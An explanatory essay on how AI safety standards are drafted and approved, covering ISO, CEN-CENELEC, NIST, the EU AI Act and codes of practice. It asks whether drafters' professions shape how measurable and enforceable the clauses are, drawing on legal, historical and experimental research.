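# Who drafts AI safety standards and how that shapes what gets specified

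## What an AI safety standard is and how one gets written

An AI safety standard is a document that sets out requirements or guidance, for repeated use, on how organisations should build, test and run AI systems so that they do less harm. Some standards define terms. Others list the procedures a company must have in place, or describe a test and how to score it. Governments rely on standards because AI laws tend to require broad qualities, such as accuracy or human oversight, and leave others to work out what an engineer or auditor should do.

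The person drafting a standard may be an engineer, a lawyer, an ethicist, a specialist in company procedures, or an employee of the firm that the text will bind. Their training may affect what they write, with engineers favoring numbers and lawyers favoring definitions, but this effect is hard to isolate because drafters from different professions usually differ in other ways too. A committee of engineers and a company's safety team, for example, also differ in who pays them, how they vote, how long they have, and what legal effect their finished text has. Separating these influences requires some knowledge of what the documents are and when in the drafting process a given person can change the wording.

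### Five kinds of document

People in AI policy use the word "standard" loosely. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, notes that it is often unclear which kind they mean. Sorting the documents by issuer and legal effect helps distinguish them.

Formal standards come from organisations with written procedures for reaching consensus. The main international ones are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which formed a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, also writes AI standards, though Fort notes that its participants are disproportionately American. All of these are private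 bodies, and their standards are mostly voluntary, but a standard can become binding when a law refers to it.

Government frameworks are guidance from public agencies. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement science. Companies can choose whether to follow it, and NIST does not penalise those that don't.

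A code of practice is more closely tied to the law. The EU's 2024 AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and these companies can choose to meet them by following a code endorsed by the European Commission. The duties are mandatory, and the Commission set August 2, 2026 as the date for its AI Office to begin enforcing them, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

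Consortium benchmarks come from groups such as MLCommons, in which companies and academics agree on a set of test questions and a way to score the answers. These benchmarks have no legal effect of their own, and their influence depends on whether customers and competitors care about the scores.

The last kind is the frontier safety policy, in which an AI company says which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The company writes the policy and can change it. Signatories to the EU code are expected to write a document of this type, and some US state laws now require large developers to publish one.

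Standards can also be sorted by purpose. Fort borrows a taxonomy with five categories: terminology, process and management, measurement, product testing and performance, and interfaces between systems. Process and management includes management-system standards, which set requirements for an organisation's procedures rather than its product's properties. A company could follow every clause of such a standard and still release a poor model. This difference matters when comparing drafters, because whether a standard covers procedures or test scores affects how easily compliance can be measured, regardless of who wrote the standard. Fort found that, as of 2024, standards bodies had concentrated on terminology and were starting to turn to process, but had done much less on measurement and testing.

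### From proposal to publication

ISO has 173 members, one organisation per country, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) in the United States or DIN in Germany. Companies and individuals cannot join, so anyone who wants to influence a text has to go through one of these national bodies or through an organisation with liaison status, which lets that organisation follow a committee's work. ISO's guide lists six stages from idea to published standard, and different people can change the wording at different stages.

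The first stage is a proposal. The national bodies active in the relevant committee, called participating members or P-members, have three months to vote on it. A simple majority must approve it, and at least five must actively support the work and name experts for it. The proposal contains hardly any draft text, but the proposer's choice of subject limits what later drafters can discuss.

A working group of those experts, led by a chair called a convener, then writes and revises working drafts until its members agree. The experts act as individuals at this stage, not as delegates of their countries. If a drafter's profession directly affects the wording, it most likely does so here, since an individual can bring a paragraph and argue for it in person.

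The agreed draft goes to the parent committee, where the P-members comment and vote, so control passes from individuals to countries. Under the ISO directives, the rulebook for this work, each national body is to consider all the interests at home when it settles its position. ANSI likewise says delegations must represent more than the views of the experts' employers. An engineer who dislikes a clause must therefore persuade colleagues at home to file a comment. The directives also discourage delegations from bringing substantial new comments to meetings, because the other delegations could not consult at home first. This gives an advantage to people who have time to prepare written comments early, whatever their profession.

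The draft then goes to public enquiry. Every ISO member body receives it for three months and circulates it to as wide a range of people in its country as it can. People outside the committee can request changes to the wording at this stage, but only their national body can pass the requests on. The draft passes only if two-thirds of the committee's P-members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. If it fails, the committee has to revise it.

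Members then have two months to vote on a final draft. The thresholds are the same, but this time they can vote only yes or no. Members who vote no must rely on their technical reasons to persuade the committee to reopen the text, which it does only if the vote fails. If the draft passes, ISO's central secretariat publishes it.

Suppose a committee has 30 P-members, 10 other countries also vote, and no one abstains. If 10 P-members vote against a draft and everyone else votes for it, the draft passes, because 20 of the 30 P-members are in favour and the votes against make up exactly a quarter of the 40 cast. An eleventh vote against, from any country, would defeat it.

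Most disputes should end before that point, because the directives also require consensus, including the "resolution of substantial objections". Consensus doesn't require unanimity, as the thresholds show, but a committee has to address a serious objection and cannot simply outvote it. This gives a determined minority some influence over the wording.

Countries hold the votes, and each country's vote counts equally. The ISO directives state a "one member/country, one vote" principle for joint ISO and IEC project committees, and Fort describes national delegations in the two organisations as generally having an equal vote. A country with no large AI developer therefore has the same voting power as the United States. Professions and companies have no vote, although the voting rule does not prevent a multinational firm from having staff in several national delegations. Liaison organisations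 also have no vote. ISO's published list of them for SC 42 includes MLCommons, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Commission.

### How a private text gains legal force in Europe

The EU has gone further than most governments in tying standards to law. Since 1985 it has restricted many of its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards bodies. The AI Act does the same for high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in areas such as hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. The European Commission explained this arrangement in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

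1. The law states what a system or its provider must achieve, in general terms.
2. The Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request. For AI it did so in 2023, before the Act had passed, and issued an amended request in 2025. The requested topics include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
3. CEN and CENELEC draft the text in JTC 21, hold a public enquiry and put the result to a formal vote of their members. Commission officials attend as observers. They can explain the law and warn of problems, but they neither draft nor vote.
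4. The Commission assesses the finished standard against the law and its own request, with a checklist that covers, among other things, whether the tests are objectively verifiable.
5. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The text is now a harmonised standard with legal effect.

That effect is the presumption of conformity, which means anyone who follows a cited standard is taken to comply with the parts of the law it covers. The European Commission's Q&A page *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* says the presumption shifts the burden of proof onto public authorities "to disprove conformity". It says only harmonised standards carry this benefit, so a company that signs a code of practice does not get it.

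The European Commission influences a standard's wording only indirectly. It can refuse to cite a standard, or write its own "common specifications" to replace a deficient one, but it may not interfere with the technical content during drafting. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. Existing international standards do not automatically qualify. The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 management-system standard for AI, unsuitable for the Act's quality-management duty, partly because "risk" means different things in the two texts.

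JTC 21 instead wrote EN 18286, the first standard to complete the whole route. It sets requirements for the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must run, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption by CEN and CENELEC to 12 July 2026 and the publication of its reference in the Official Journal to 14 October. Providers will not benefit from the presumption until the high-risk rules apply, which the EU has postponed until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own regulation.

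The people who draft such a text make policy choices as well as technical ones. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, CEN and CENELEC have to settle "broader discretionary choices" about how the design and use of high-risk systems should protect fundamental rights. A committee that decides how much error to tolerate in a hiring tool is also making a decision about fairness, even if none of its members trained in law or ethics.

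### Measurable, open to loopholes, enforceable

A requirement is measurable if two competent assessors with the same evidence would agree on whether a party has met it. It is enforceable if someone other than the regulated party can detect a breach and impose a consequence. A loophole is wording that lets a party satisfy the text while defeating its stated purpose.

The EU's code for general-purpose AI shows how the first two can conflict. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code's Measure 8.1 requires a provider to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. Two assessors could readily agree on whether a company's document allocates all four, at least once they agreed on what the terms mean, so the requirement is close to measurable. (The same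 publication finds this the measure most in need of clarification.) But if Measure 8.1 stood alone, a company could evade its purpose by giving "risk oversight" to somebody with no staff and no time. Measure 8.2 partly closes this loophole by requiring "appropriate resources" for the people in these roles. Assessors may well disagree about what is appropriate, though, so closing the loophole also makes compliance harder to measure.

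A requirement can be measurable without being enforceable. A company might promise, in its own safety policy, to run a named test every six months. That promise is measurable, but it isn't enforceable if only the company holds the test records and nobody can penalise it for skipping a round. Wording can also make a requirement hard to enforce. A discretion clause, such as "where appropriate" or "as we judge necessary", lets the regulated party decide whether it has complied, so an outsider has little to point to as a breach.

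### The kinds of drafter

Engineers here are people who build or test AI systems and other software. Management-system specialists come from quality and security auditing. They write requirements for policies, assigned responsibilities, records and periodic reviews, and some also audit companies against the resulting standards. Lawyers ask what a clause obliges a party to do and how it fits with existing law. Ethicists, who include philosophers and some social scientists, try to derive requirements from values such as fairness or autonomy. NIST employs many measurement scientists, who ask whether a test measures what it is supposed to and whether a second laboratory would get the same result.

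Company safety staff are hard to classify by profession. They are often engineers or researchers by training, but they also include lawyers and policy specialists. Their employer distinguishes them from other drafters, so if their texts differ from an engineering committee's, profession may not be the reason.

Mixed groups usually write formal standards. CEN-CENELEC lists separate JTC 21 working groups for engineering, operational matters, cybersecurity and "foundational and societal aspects". The operational group was responsible for EN 18286, and its convener comes from Small Business Standards, an association that represents small firms. ANEC, a European consumer organisation, also contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

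It is hard to be more exact about who wrote what. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the online platform where JTC 21 keeps its documents shows which national body appointed each expert, but no other affiliation. The committee's code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or employer. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry in November 2026 with no finding of maladministration, according to the case record for the European Commission (2026) reply. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Ombudsman still pressed for more openness from the organisations that draft the standards.

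## Why a drafter's profession might change the text, and what else might

Even if JTC 21 named the author of every clause, the names would not show whether an engineer's training had shaped the wording. A researcher would also need some idea of how they would expect an engineer's clause to differ from a lawyer's, and of what else could cause the same difference. Scholars of law, history, sociology and political science have offered several answers. Most of them studied older subjects, such as dams, company accounts and employment law, so applying their ideas to AI is an extrapolation.

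### The cost of precision

"Do not exceed 100 km/h" is a precise rule, while "Drive at a reasonable speed" is an open-ended norm that leaves a court to decide afterwards how fast was too fast. (Legal scholars call an open-ended norm a "standard", which has nothing to do with standards bodies.) In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares the work each takes to write and to apply. A precise rule takes more work to write, because the drafters have to decide its content in advance, but less to apply, because nobody has to work the content out again for each case.

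Suppose a precise clause costs 500,000 euros more to draft than a vague one, because somebody has to develop and check a test, but saves 2,000 euros each time an assessor applies it. The savings cover the extra cost after 500,000 / 2,000 = 250 applications. A company that applies its own safety policy to four models a year would need more than sixty years to reach that number. If 1,000 providers each apply a European standard once a year, they reach it in three months. If AI changes so fast that the test needs replacing every two years, the savings cover the extra cost only if the clause is applied at least 125 times a year.

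A drafter's profession can affect this calculation by changing the cost of developing a test. If engineers could develop the same test for 200,000 euros, they would break even after 100 applications. A cost-minded engineer and a cost-minded lawyer would both write the vague clause if they expected 50 applications and the precise one if they expected 1,000. Their choices would differ only between 100 and 250 applications. A committee may also write vaguely even when precision would be cheaper overall, because its members often do the extra drafting while assessors and companies get the savings later.

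Kaplow also distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A short rule can settle everything in advance, and an open-ended norm can become quite detailed as courts or regulators decide cases. Compliance with a clause that looks vague at publication may therefore be much easier to measure a few years later.

### Why experts turn to numbers

In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, the historian Porter (1996) argues that distrust leads experts to give up their own judgment in favour of a calculation. Cost does not explain this choice. Experts can rely on judgment if outsiders trust them, but under attack they need methods that outsiders can check. The essay draws on Porter's 1995 book *Trust in Numbers*.

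Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. From 1936 the Corps had to show that a flood-control project's benefits would exceed its costs before Congress could authorise it. The members of Congress who oversaw this work wanted projects for their own districts and rarely examined the figures closely. Electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business, sent people to the hearings to question the Corps about its sampling methods, freight forecasts and interest rates. Then the Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, fought for over a decade about a dam on California's Kings River, using different methods that gave contradictory results. Disputes like this led the government to push for uniform methods.

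Porter warns against putting all this down to "the nature of engineers to want to quantify everything". The Corps calculated loosely while its overseers were friendly, and tightened its methods when rivals, including railways, challenged them. American accountants also came under pressure. In the 1920s and 1930s some of their leaders argued that company accounts needed professional interpretation, but regulators wanted standardised categories, and the profession set up its own standards board to stop a government agency from dictating everything. Two professions with different training therefore responded similarly to outside pressure. But the evidence is historical, and other things changed too. Spending on water projects grew enormously in the same years, which would have called for more careful accounting even without hostile railways.

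If Porter is right, engineers at an AI company will leave room for judgment in an internal policy but specify numbers in a standard they write on a committee where competitors and consumer groups can challenge them. If their training matters more, their clauses should look alike in both documents.

Numbers that experts adopt under pressure are not necessarily good ones, so a measurable clause can still measure the wrong thing. Porter notes that legal accounts can mislead, and that taxpayers look for loopholes even in a detailed tax code. The authorities respond with more regulations, and tax accountants then look for loopholes in those. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly notes that trust in numbers may depend less on their solidity than on the needs of experts and their clients.

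### How a duty turns into a procedure

Companies can also respond to a vague duty by setting up procedures. In *Working law*, the sociologist Lauren Edelman argues that US employment discrimination law is so broad and ambiguous that managers play a critical role in deciding what it means in practice. Virtually all companies now have antidiscrimination policies, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior jobs.

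Courts have tended to accept such policies as evidence of compliance. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly inferred, from the mere presence of structures such as grievance procedures, that an employer had not discriminated. Judges did this most when plaintiffs lacked clout and when the legal theory required them to rule on something unobservable inside the organisation. The second condition seems relevant to AI, because an assessor can easily see whether a developer has a risk committee but cannot directly observe how its model will respond to every future request.

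The inference appears to affect who wins. Krieger, Best and Edelman analysed a representative sample of federal opinions and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such structures uncritically. Some of this link may not be causal, because a judge who already favoured the employer might cite its procedures to justify the decision. But the pattern was especially strong in opinions by liberal judges, so it is harder to attribute to conservative judges siding with business.

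When a duty is vague and its outcome is hard to observe, almost any drafter would have a reason to write procedures. Management-system specialists might seem the most likely to do so, since it is their trade, but Edelman's account of how duties become procedures doesn't depend on them. Managers, lawyers and judges all contributed.

*Professional Construction of Law* (1992) comes closer to isolating the effect of a profession. It concerns a legal theory that lets US employees sue, in limited circumstances, when an employer fires them without good cause. It estimated the real risk to employers from published cases in six states, then compared that with the risk described in personnel and law journals. The journals greatly exaggerated the risk. This is good evidence that professional writing can depart from the facts in a consistent direction, but the reason could be training or self-interest,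 since both professions can expect more work from employers who fear lawsuits.

### Whose wording survives

When drafters disagree, the best-organised side may win regardless of its members' training. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) summarises political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli's survey of more than 2,000 firms and over 200 interviews about ISO, IEC and the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes rules for financial reporting. They found that influence in these bodies depends on learning about proposals early and speaking with a single voice. American institutions help their firms do this in finance but not in product standards, and European institutions do the reverse, so US interests tend to prevail in financial rules and European interests in product rules. Economic power alone cannot explain this, because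 neither economy tends to prevail in both areas.

This theory suggests that successful amendments in an AI committee would come from well-coordinated delegations, whether their members are engineers or lawyers. It is less useful for predicting the quality of the text, because a coordinated delegation could use its influence to secure a strict test or to remove one.

Other scholars give engineers a larger role. Yates and Murphy, in *Engineering rules*, trace organised standard-setting to the 1880s, when engineers wanted to prove they were professionals. Yates, a business historian, told MIT News that many early advocates had a "social movement-like fervor" and thought that standards would create world peace. Yates and Murphy suggest that consensus standard-setting follows "a very different logic from either commerce or politics", rooted in a commitment to the public good. If so, engineers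 should be willing to accept a sound technical solution that costs their employers money.

Büthe doubts this claim in *Engineers as Visionaries?*, a review of the book, and Yates and Murphy themselves soften it in their conclusion. Büthe asked an admittedly unscientific sample of engineering colleagues in Munich about standards. About half saw standards mainly as an unwelcome constraint and generally refused to help write them. Those who valued standards said that young engineers expect the work to be purely technical and often leave in frustration when they encounter commercial interests and coalition building. Comparisons between professions may therefore mislead, because the engineers on a committee chose to join and stayed, and they may not write like engineers in general.

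The older successes may also be a poor guide to safety standards. When American workshops adopted a common screw thread in the nineteenth century, nearly everyone gained from agreeing on a size, and the exact size mattered less. A limit on dangerous model behaviour burdens any company that fails it, which gives that company a reason to dispute where the limit is set.

### One duty, written four ways

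Drafters from different professions might write the same duty differently, for example the duty that a model must not give serious help with a biological weapon. The clauses below are illustrations and do not come from any published text.

- Engineer: "The developer shall test the model on 300 prompts, drawn at random from the reference set of weapon-related requests. Two qualified biologists shall grade each answer. The model passes if they grade no answer as serious help."
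- Lawyer: "A provider shall not supply a model that gives material assistance to a person seeking to develop a biological weapon. Material assistance means information that substantially increases that person's ability to do so, compared with public sources. A provider that took all reasonable precautions is not in breach."
- Ethicist: "Developers should protect people from biological catastrophe, including people who have no say in how AI develops. Where this aim conflicts with a model's benefits to medicine, developers should weigh the two fairly and explain their decision publicly."
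- Management-system specialist: "The organisation shall maintain a process for identifying and treating biological misuse risks. It shall appoint a responsible manager, record each assessment and review the process at planned intervals."

The engineer's clause is the easiest to check against the model itself, but passing all 300 tests shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the model gives serious help with probability p on each prompt, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.0099. A model with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such test runs. When there are no failures, the upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests.

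A model that fails once in every 1,000 prompts would still pass all 300 prompts about 74% of the time, and it would give serious help about 1,000 times in a million similar requests. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. The tests must also be independent. If the 300 prompts were 30 requests in ten wordings each, and the model responded the same way to every wording of a request, the bound would be nearer 10%.

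Moreover, the bound applies only to prompts like those in the reference set. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, make the more general point that the engineers who build a large language model cannot anticipate and test all its possible uses. A developer could train the model to refuse the kinds of request in the reference set, but the model might still help somebody who split the project into innocent-looking questions. A developer could also rerun the test until the model passed. A model with a 1% failure rate has only about a 5% chance of passing any one run, but a 63% chance of passing at least once in 20. The clause would therefore need to make developers report every run.

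The lawyer's clause covers the person who splits up the project, because it prohibits the assistance however somebody obtains it. A regulator could use the clause after an incident that no test had covered. The defences leave a loophole, because a provider could argue that a determined person would have found the information in public sources anyway, or that its precautions were reasonable by industry standards. Two assessors might well disagree about both arguments until a court had decided a few cases.

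Of the four clauses, only the ethicist's mentions the conflict with medical research, which a drafter concentrating on the test might miss. It is also the hardest to enforce, because the developer does the weighing and almost any published explanation would satisfy the text.

An auditor could check the management-system clause quickly by asking for the manager's name and the records. But a company could assess the risk every quarter, record it as acceptable each time, and still supply a model that answers every weapon-related question. Edelman's research gives reason to fear this outcome, in which following the procedure is accepted in place of achieving the result.

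A committee could combine these clauses, for instance by requiring a process that includes the 300-prompt test and keeping the legal prohibition for cases the process misses. It would then be hard to tell from the finished text who contributed what. Drafters may also prefer clauses that are not typical of their profession. An engineer who distrusts the reference set might prefer the lawyer's prohibition, while a lawyer might want the test because it gives a client a clear threshold.

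### Other causes of the same differences

At least five other causes could make one text more precise than another.

Besides profession, the most obvious influence on a drafter is the employer's interest. A company benefits from vague wording where a precise test would delay its product, but from precise wording where it already passes the test and its competitors don't. Training should make engineers favour good tests in both situations. Researchers could therefore compare engineers and lawyers from the same company with engineers from universities. If the company's engineers and lawyers request the same changes and the university engineers oppose them, the employer probably matters more than the profession. Comparing the same drafters before and after they change employers would be even better, since their training stays the same.

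Consensus rules may weaken a clause that each drafter alone would have written precisely. If several delegations object to a numerical limit, "an appropriate level" may be the only wording that can pass the vote. Comparing successive drafts can help show whether this happened. A number that appears in the working draft but disappears after the comment stage suggests bargaining, while a clause that was vague from the start suggests that its author wanted it vague. However, experienced drafters may anticipate objections and leave the number out of the first draft. A stronger test would compare standards drafters with people of the same profession who write without needing consensus.

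Legal effect can make the wording more or less precise. The European Commission's check for verifiable tests encourages precision, but companies have more reason to fight a precise clause once it carries legal weight. Officials may also shape the text themselves. Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux* (2026), report that the EU has, "by its own admission", taken an active part in working-group discussions on AI, especially about fundamental rights. That sounds more hands-on than the observer's role the Commission described to the Ombudsman. It also makes the influence of ethicists and lawyers harder to detect, because one would expect them to influence the text on rights too. The most useful evidence would come from a working group that wrote two texts on similar subjects, only one of them for legal use. If the members stayed the same but the wording differed, their professions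 could not explain the difference.

Short deadlines favour procedures, because a test takes much longer to develop and validate than a list of responsibilities takes to write. Even a committee made up entirely of engineers might choose the list if it had only six months. If the same people add tests to the second edition when they have more time, the deadline was probably why the first edition had none. If they have the time and a usable test and still leave it out, the deadline probably wasn't the reason.

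That assumes a usable test exists, and for many AI risks the science of measurement is immature. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures and regulators struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly. They propose that governments license private regulators and set the outcomes these must achieve, either as metrics or as principles. Their example of a metric is how often a bank's system approves fraudulent transactions, which can be counted. Their examples of principles include a ban on hiring practices with an "unjustifiable" disparate impact, which requires judgment. The subject may therefore determine the form of a clause before anyone chooses a drafter. Researchers can check this within a single document. Immature measurement is the better explanation if the same people wrote numbers for properties with established tests and procedures for everything else. Profession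 becomes more plausible if engineers and lawyers had the same test available and only the engineers used it.

Comparing finished documents can also mislead, because the type of text can determine who writes it. An organisation that has decided to produce a management-system standard will recruit management-system specialists, and the standard will be full of procedures whether or not their training affected the text. Experiments in which people write or encode the same rule can avoid this problem, because the researchers choose the task before they know who will do it.

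## Experiments in which people write or encode the same rule

In each experiment described here, several people wrote or encoded the same rule, on a subject such as speed limits, copyright, bankruptcy or crime. None of the experiments concerned AI safety standards, but in most of them participants turned an existing law into software. This resembles the work of a committee such as JTC 21, which has to turn a broad legal duty into something an assessor can check, because both tasks involve deciding what general words require in a particular situation. However, the participants were mostly students or members of the public who worked for hours or days, had no employer with a stake in the result, and did not have to get their text through a vote.

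### One speed limit, 52 programs

In "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?", a chapter of the book *Robot Law*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues tested whether programmers would encode a seemingly unambiguous rule, the speed limit, in the same way. They gave 52 programmers the speeds that a car's sensor had recorded over an hour-long commute, along with the speed limits on the route. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program to issue tickets. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

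The programmers were third-year computing students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks for the task, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). One group had to implement "the letter of the law", while another worked from a detailed specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked. Some students, especially in the first group, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Since the students had similar training, the different instructions probably account for some of the spread in their results.

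The students also had to make choices that the speed limit didn't settle. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) mentions one, whether to tolerate minor infractions, and the researchers add another, how to count offences. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second, and a driver goes 4 mph over the limit for three minutes, slows down briefly, then goes 4 mph over again for two minutes. A program that treats every reading over the limit as an offence issues 300 tickets. One that treats each unbroken stretch of speeding as an offence issues two, and one that allows drivers 5 mph over the limit issues none.

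A numerical limit in an AI standard would raise similar questions. If a clause allowed a model three harmful answers in a test, nobody could measure compliance until the drafters said whether ten harmful answers to ten wordings of one request count as one failure or ten.

No lawyers wrote programs in this experiment, so it can't show whether they would have agreed more. But it does show how differently people with the same training can encode the same rule, and any comparison between professions has to account for that variation. A committee would probably catch some of these differences, because its members read each other's drafts.

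Afterwards, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads where their own program issued the tickets. Robohub reports that all but one said no, and she would agree only if she could build in a backdoor exception for herself. Company staff who help write a standard for their own products have a similar stake in how the rules apply to them, and they have it before they start drafting.

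### Agreeing on terms without agreeing on rules

An Australian experiment in late 2020 gives reason to doubt that turning law into code is largely literal translation, even when all the coders have legal training. People long regarded it that way, as Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) note in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*. In the experiment, three research assistants independently encoded the same four sections of Australia's Copyright Act. Each first defined a set of terms, then combined them into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, this follows".

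The researchers measured agreement between two coders by dividing the number of items they shared by the average number of items the two had written. If one coder defined 40 terms, another defined 60, and five matched, their agreement would be 5 / 50 = 10%. The actual coders averaged about 4% agreement on terms and had no rules in common.

Much of this disagreement was superficial. Coders gave the same idea different names, or wrote "if A or B, then C" as two separate rules with the same effect. When the researchers made the names and structure consistent, agreement rose to about 40% for terms and 17% for rules. But some of the remaining differences affected the meaning. The Act permits certain uses of a work for "research or study", which one coder treated as a single purpose and another as two. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, so treating them as one purpose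 risked departing from the law.

In the second week, the three coders spent two hours agreeing on key terms before they separately encoded three other sections. Agreement on terms was now about 58%, but agreement on rules was only 1%. After tidying, the figures were 85% and 39%. The two weeks aren't directly comparable, because the sections differed, and three people are too few to support a general estimate. Still, the result suggests that AI committees, which had concentrated on terminology as of 2024, may agree on vocabulary and still disagree about what the rules should be.

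### What happens when a lawyer joins the team

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, come closest to testing the effect of profession. They recruited 19 computer scientists, mostly students, and six law students, and formed 15 teams: five computer scientists working alone, four pairs of computer scientists, and six pairs of a computer scientist and a law student. The teams had up to five hours to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into an online advice tool.

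Under the excerpt, bankruptcy does not cancel debts from fraud, family support such as alimony, or student loans, although a court can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". Courts agree that each kind of debt needs separate consideration, so this part of the task had a right answer. Only two of the 15 tools got it right, one from the six mixed teams and one from the nine computing teams. Several computing teams thought that people could escape debts from fraud by taking out a student loan. Other tools stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so a user who also had student loans would not learn that a court might cancel them.

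Too few teams took part to show whether adding a law student helps. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from under 1% to about 64% for mixed teams, and from under 1% to about 48% for computing teams.

The researchers' recordings show more about why mixed teams failed. Several law students explained the law correctly in conversation but gave their partners outlines or flowcharts with gaps, such as what to tell a user with two kinds of debt. Their partners treated these documents as final and sometimes ignored later spoken corrections. In one team, the law student noticed that the tool skipped a question. The programmer replied that any problem must be in the outline, and they left the tool unchanged. Half of the law students took no part in testing.

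In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student asked how the code worked and eventually wrote instructions that resembled code. The partners also kept returning to what the statute meant.

Such handovers also happen outside the laboratory. *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language for legal texts, describes how French agencies build software that applies the law. Lawyers write a detailed specification, and programmers work from it, often without consulting the statute. An AI committee could have the same problem if its lawyers wrote a duty and its engineers separately wrote the test for it. But the committee would have much longer to find any mistakes, and outsiders could point them out during the public enquiry.

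The teams differed much more in how they handled "undue hardship", a phrase that judges interpret case by case. All six mixed teams recognised that it was ambiguous, and none of the computing teams did. If having a law student made no difference, the chance that the six teams that noticed would all be mixed is 1 in 5,005. The law students spent a median of 31 minutes on legal research, against 7 for the computer scientists. But time and access to sources can't fully explain the difference, because three computing teams found the main judicial test online and didn't use it.

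Six of the computing teams copied the phrase into their tool, leaving users to decide whether their own hardship was "undue". Two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left out the exception. Five of the six mixed teams replaced the phrase with something more definite. Several law students, for example, changed the courts' "minimal standard of living" to the federal poverty line. Anyone can check an income against the poverty line, but this version is harsher than the law, since courts have cancelled the loans of people above it. The sixth team used its tool to advise users to consult a lawyer.

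The law students chose sharp thresholds because they believed software needed them. One said of a vague phrase that "we won't be able to code it". Their choice is the opposite of what one might expect if engineers favour numbers and lawyers favour open-ended phrases. Lawyers on a standards committee might also choose sharp thresholds if they thought auditors needed a checklist, and the result could be easier to measure but further from the law's purpose.

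It might not be stricter, though, because companies on an AI committee would often stand to gain from a lenient threshold, unlike the people in the experiment.

In *The Law Doesn't Work Like a Computer* (2024), a study of software licensing, some legal practitioners say that open-source licences are hard to interpret partly because software engineers wrote most of them. This fits the computing teams' failure to notice an ambiguous phrase, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment because lawyers may be quicker to see ambiguity in other people's drafting than in their own.

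After the task, Escher and colleagues asked participants whether they would let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists said yes, even though nearly all the tools gave wrong or incomplete advice, and all six law students said no. Two computer scientists who had discussed the law at length with their partners also refused. A committee therefore shouldn't rely on its engineers' confidence that a clause captures a legal duty, especially if they have had little contact with lawyers.

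The researchers compare their set-up to hackathons and small non-profit projects, and caution against applying the results to well-funded teams with long timelines. Experienced standards drafters may have learned to avoid some of these mistakes. No team consisted only of law students, so the experiment shows what happens when a lawyer joins a programmer, but not what lawyers would write by themselves.

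### The same writer, two kinds of document

In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) had the same people write different documents and looked at centre-embedding, which means putting one clause in the middle of another. An example is "The developer, unless a reviewer whom the regulator has licensed approves the model, shall not release it." A plainer version is "The developer needs approval before it releases the model. The approval must come from a licensed reviewer." Centre-embedding is unusually common in real laws and makes them harder to understand.

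In the first experiment, 200 people recruited online each wrote eight short texts about crimes such as arson and bribery, some as laws and others as stories. Centre-embedding appeared in 48.1% of the sentences in laws and 5.8% of those in stories. Laws and stories differ in content, which could explain part of the gap. In a second experiment, 80 people wrote laws and also described laws unofficially, as if they were tour guides warning foreign visitors. The figures were 54.6% for laws and 25.7% for descriptions.

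The same people wrote both kinds of text, so differences in training cannot explain the results. Gibson told MIT News that people seem to understand "there's an implicit rule that this is how laws should sound". Lawyers don't seem to prefer the style. Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* describes a related study in which 105 US attorneys found contracts in legalese harder to understand than plain versions. Another group of attorneys rated the plain versions as better and no less enforceable.

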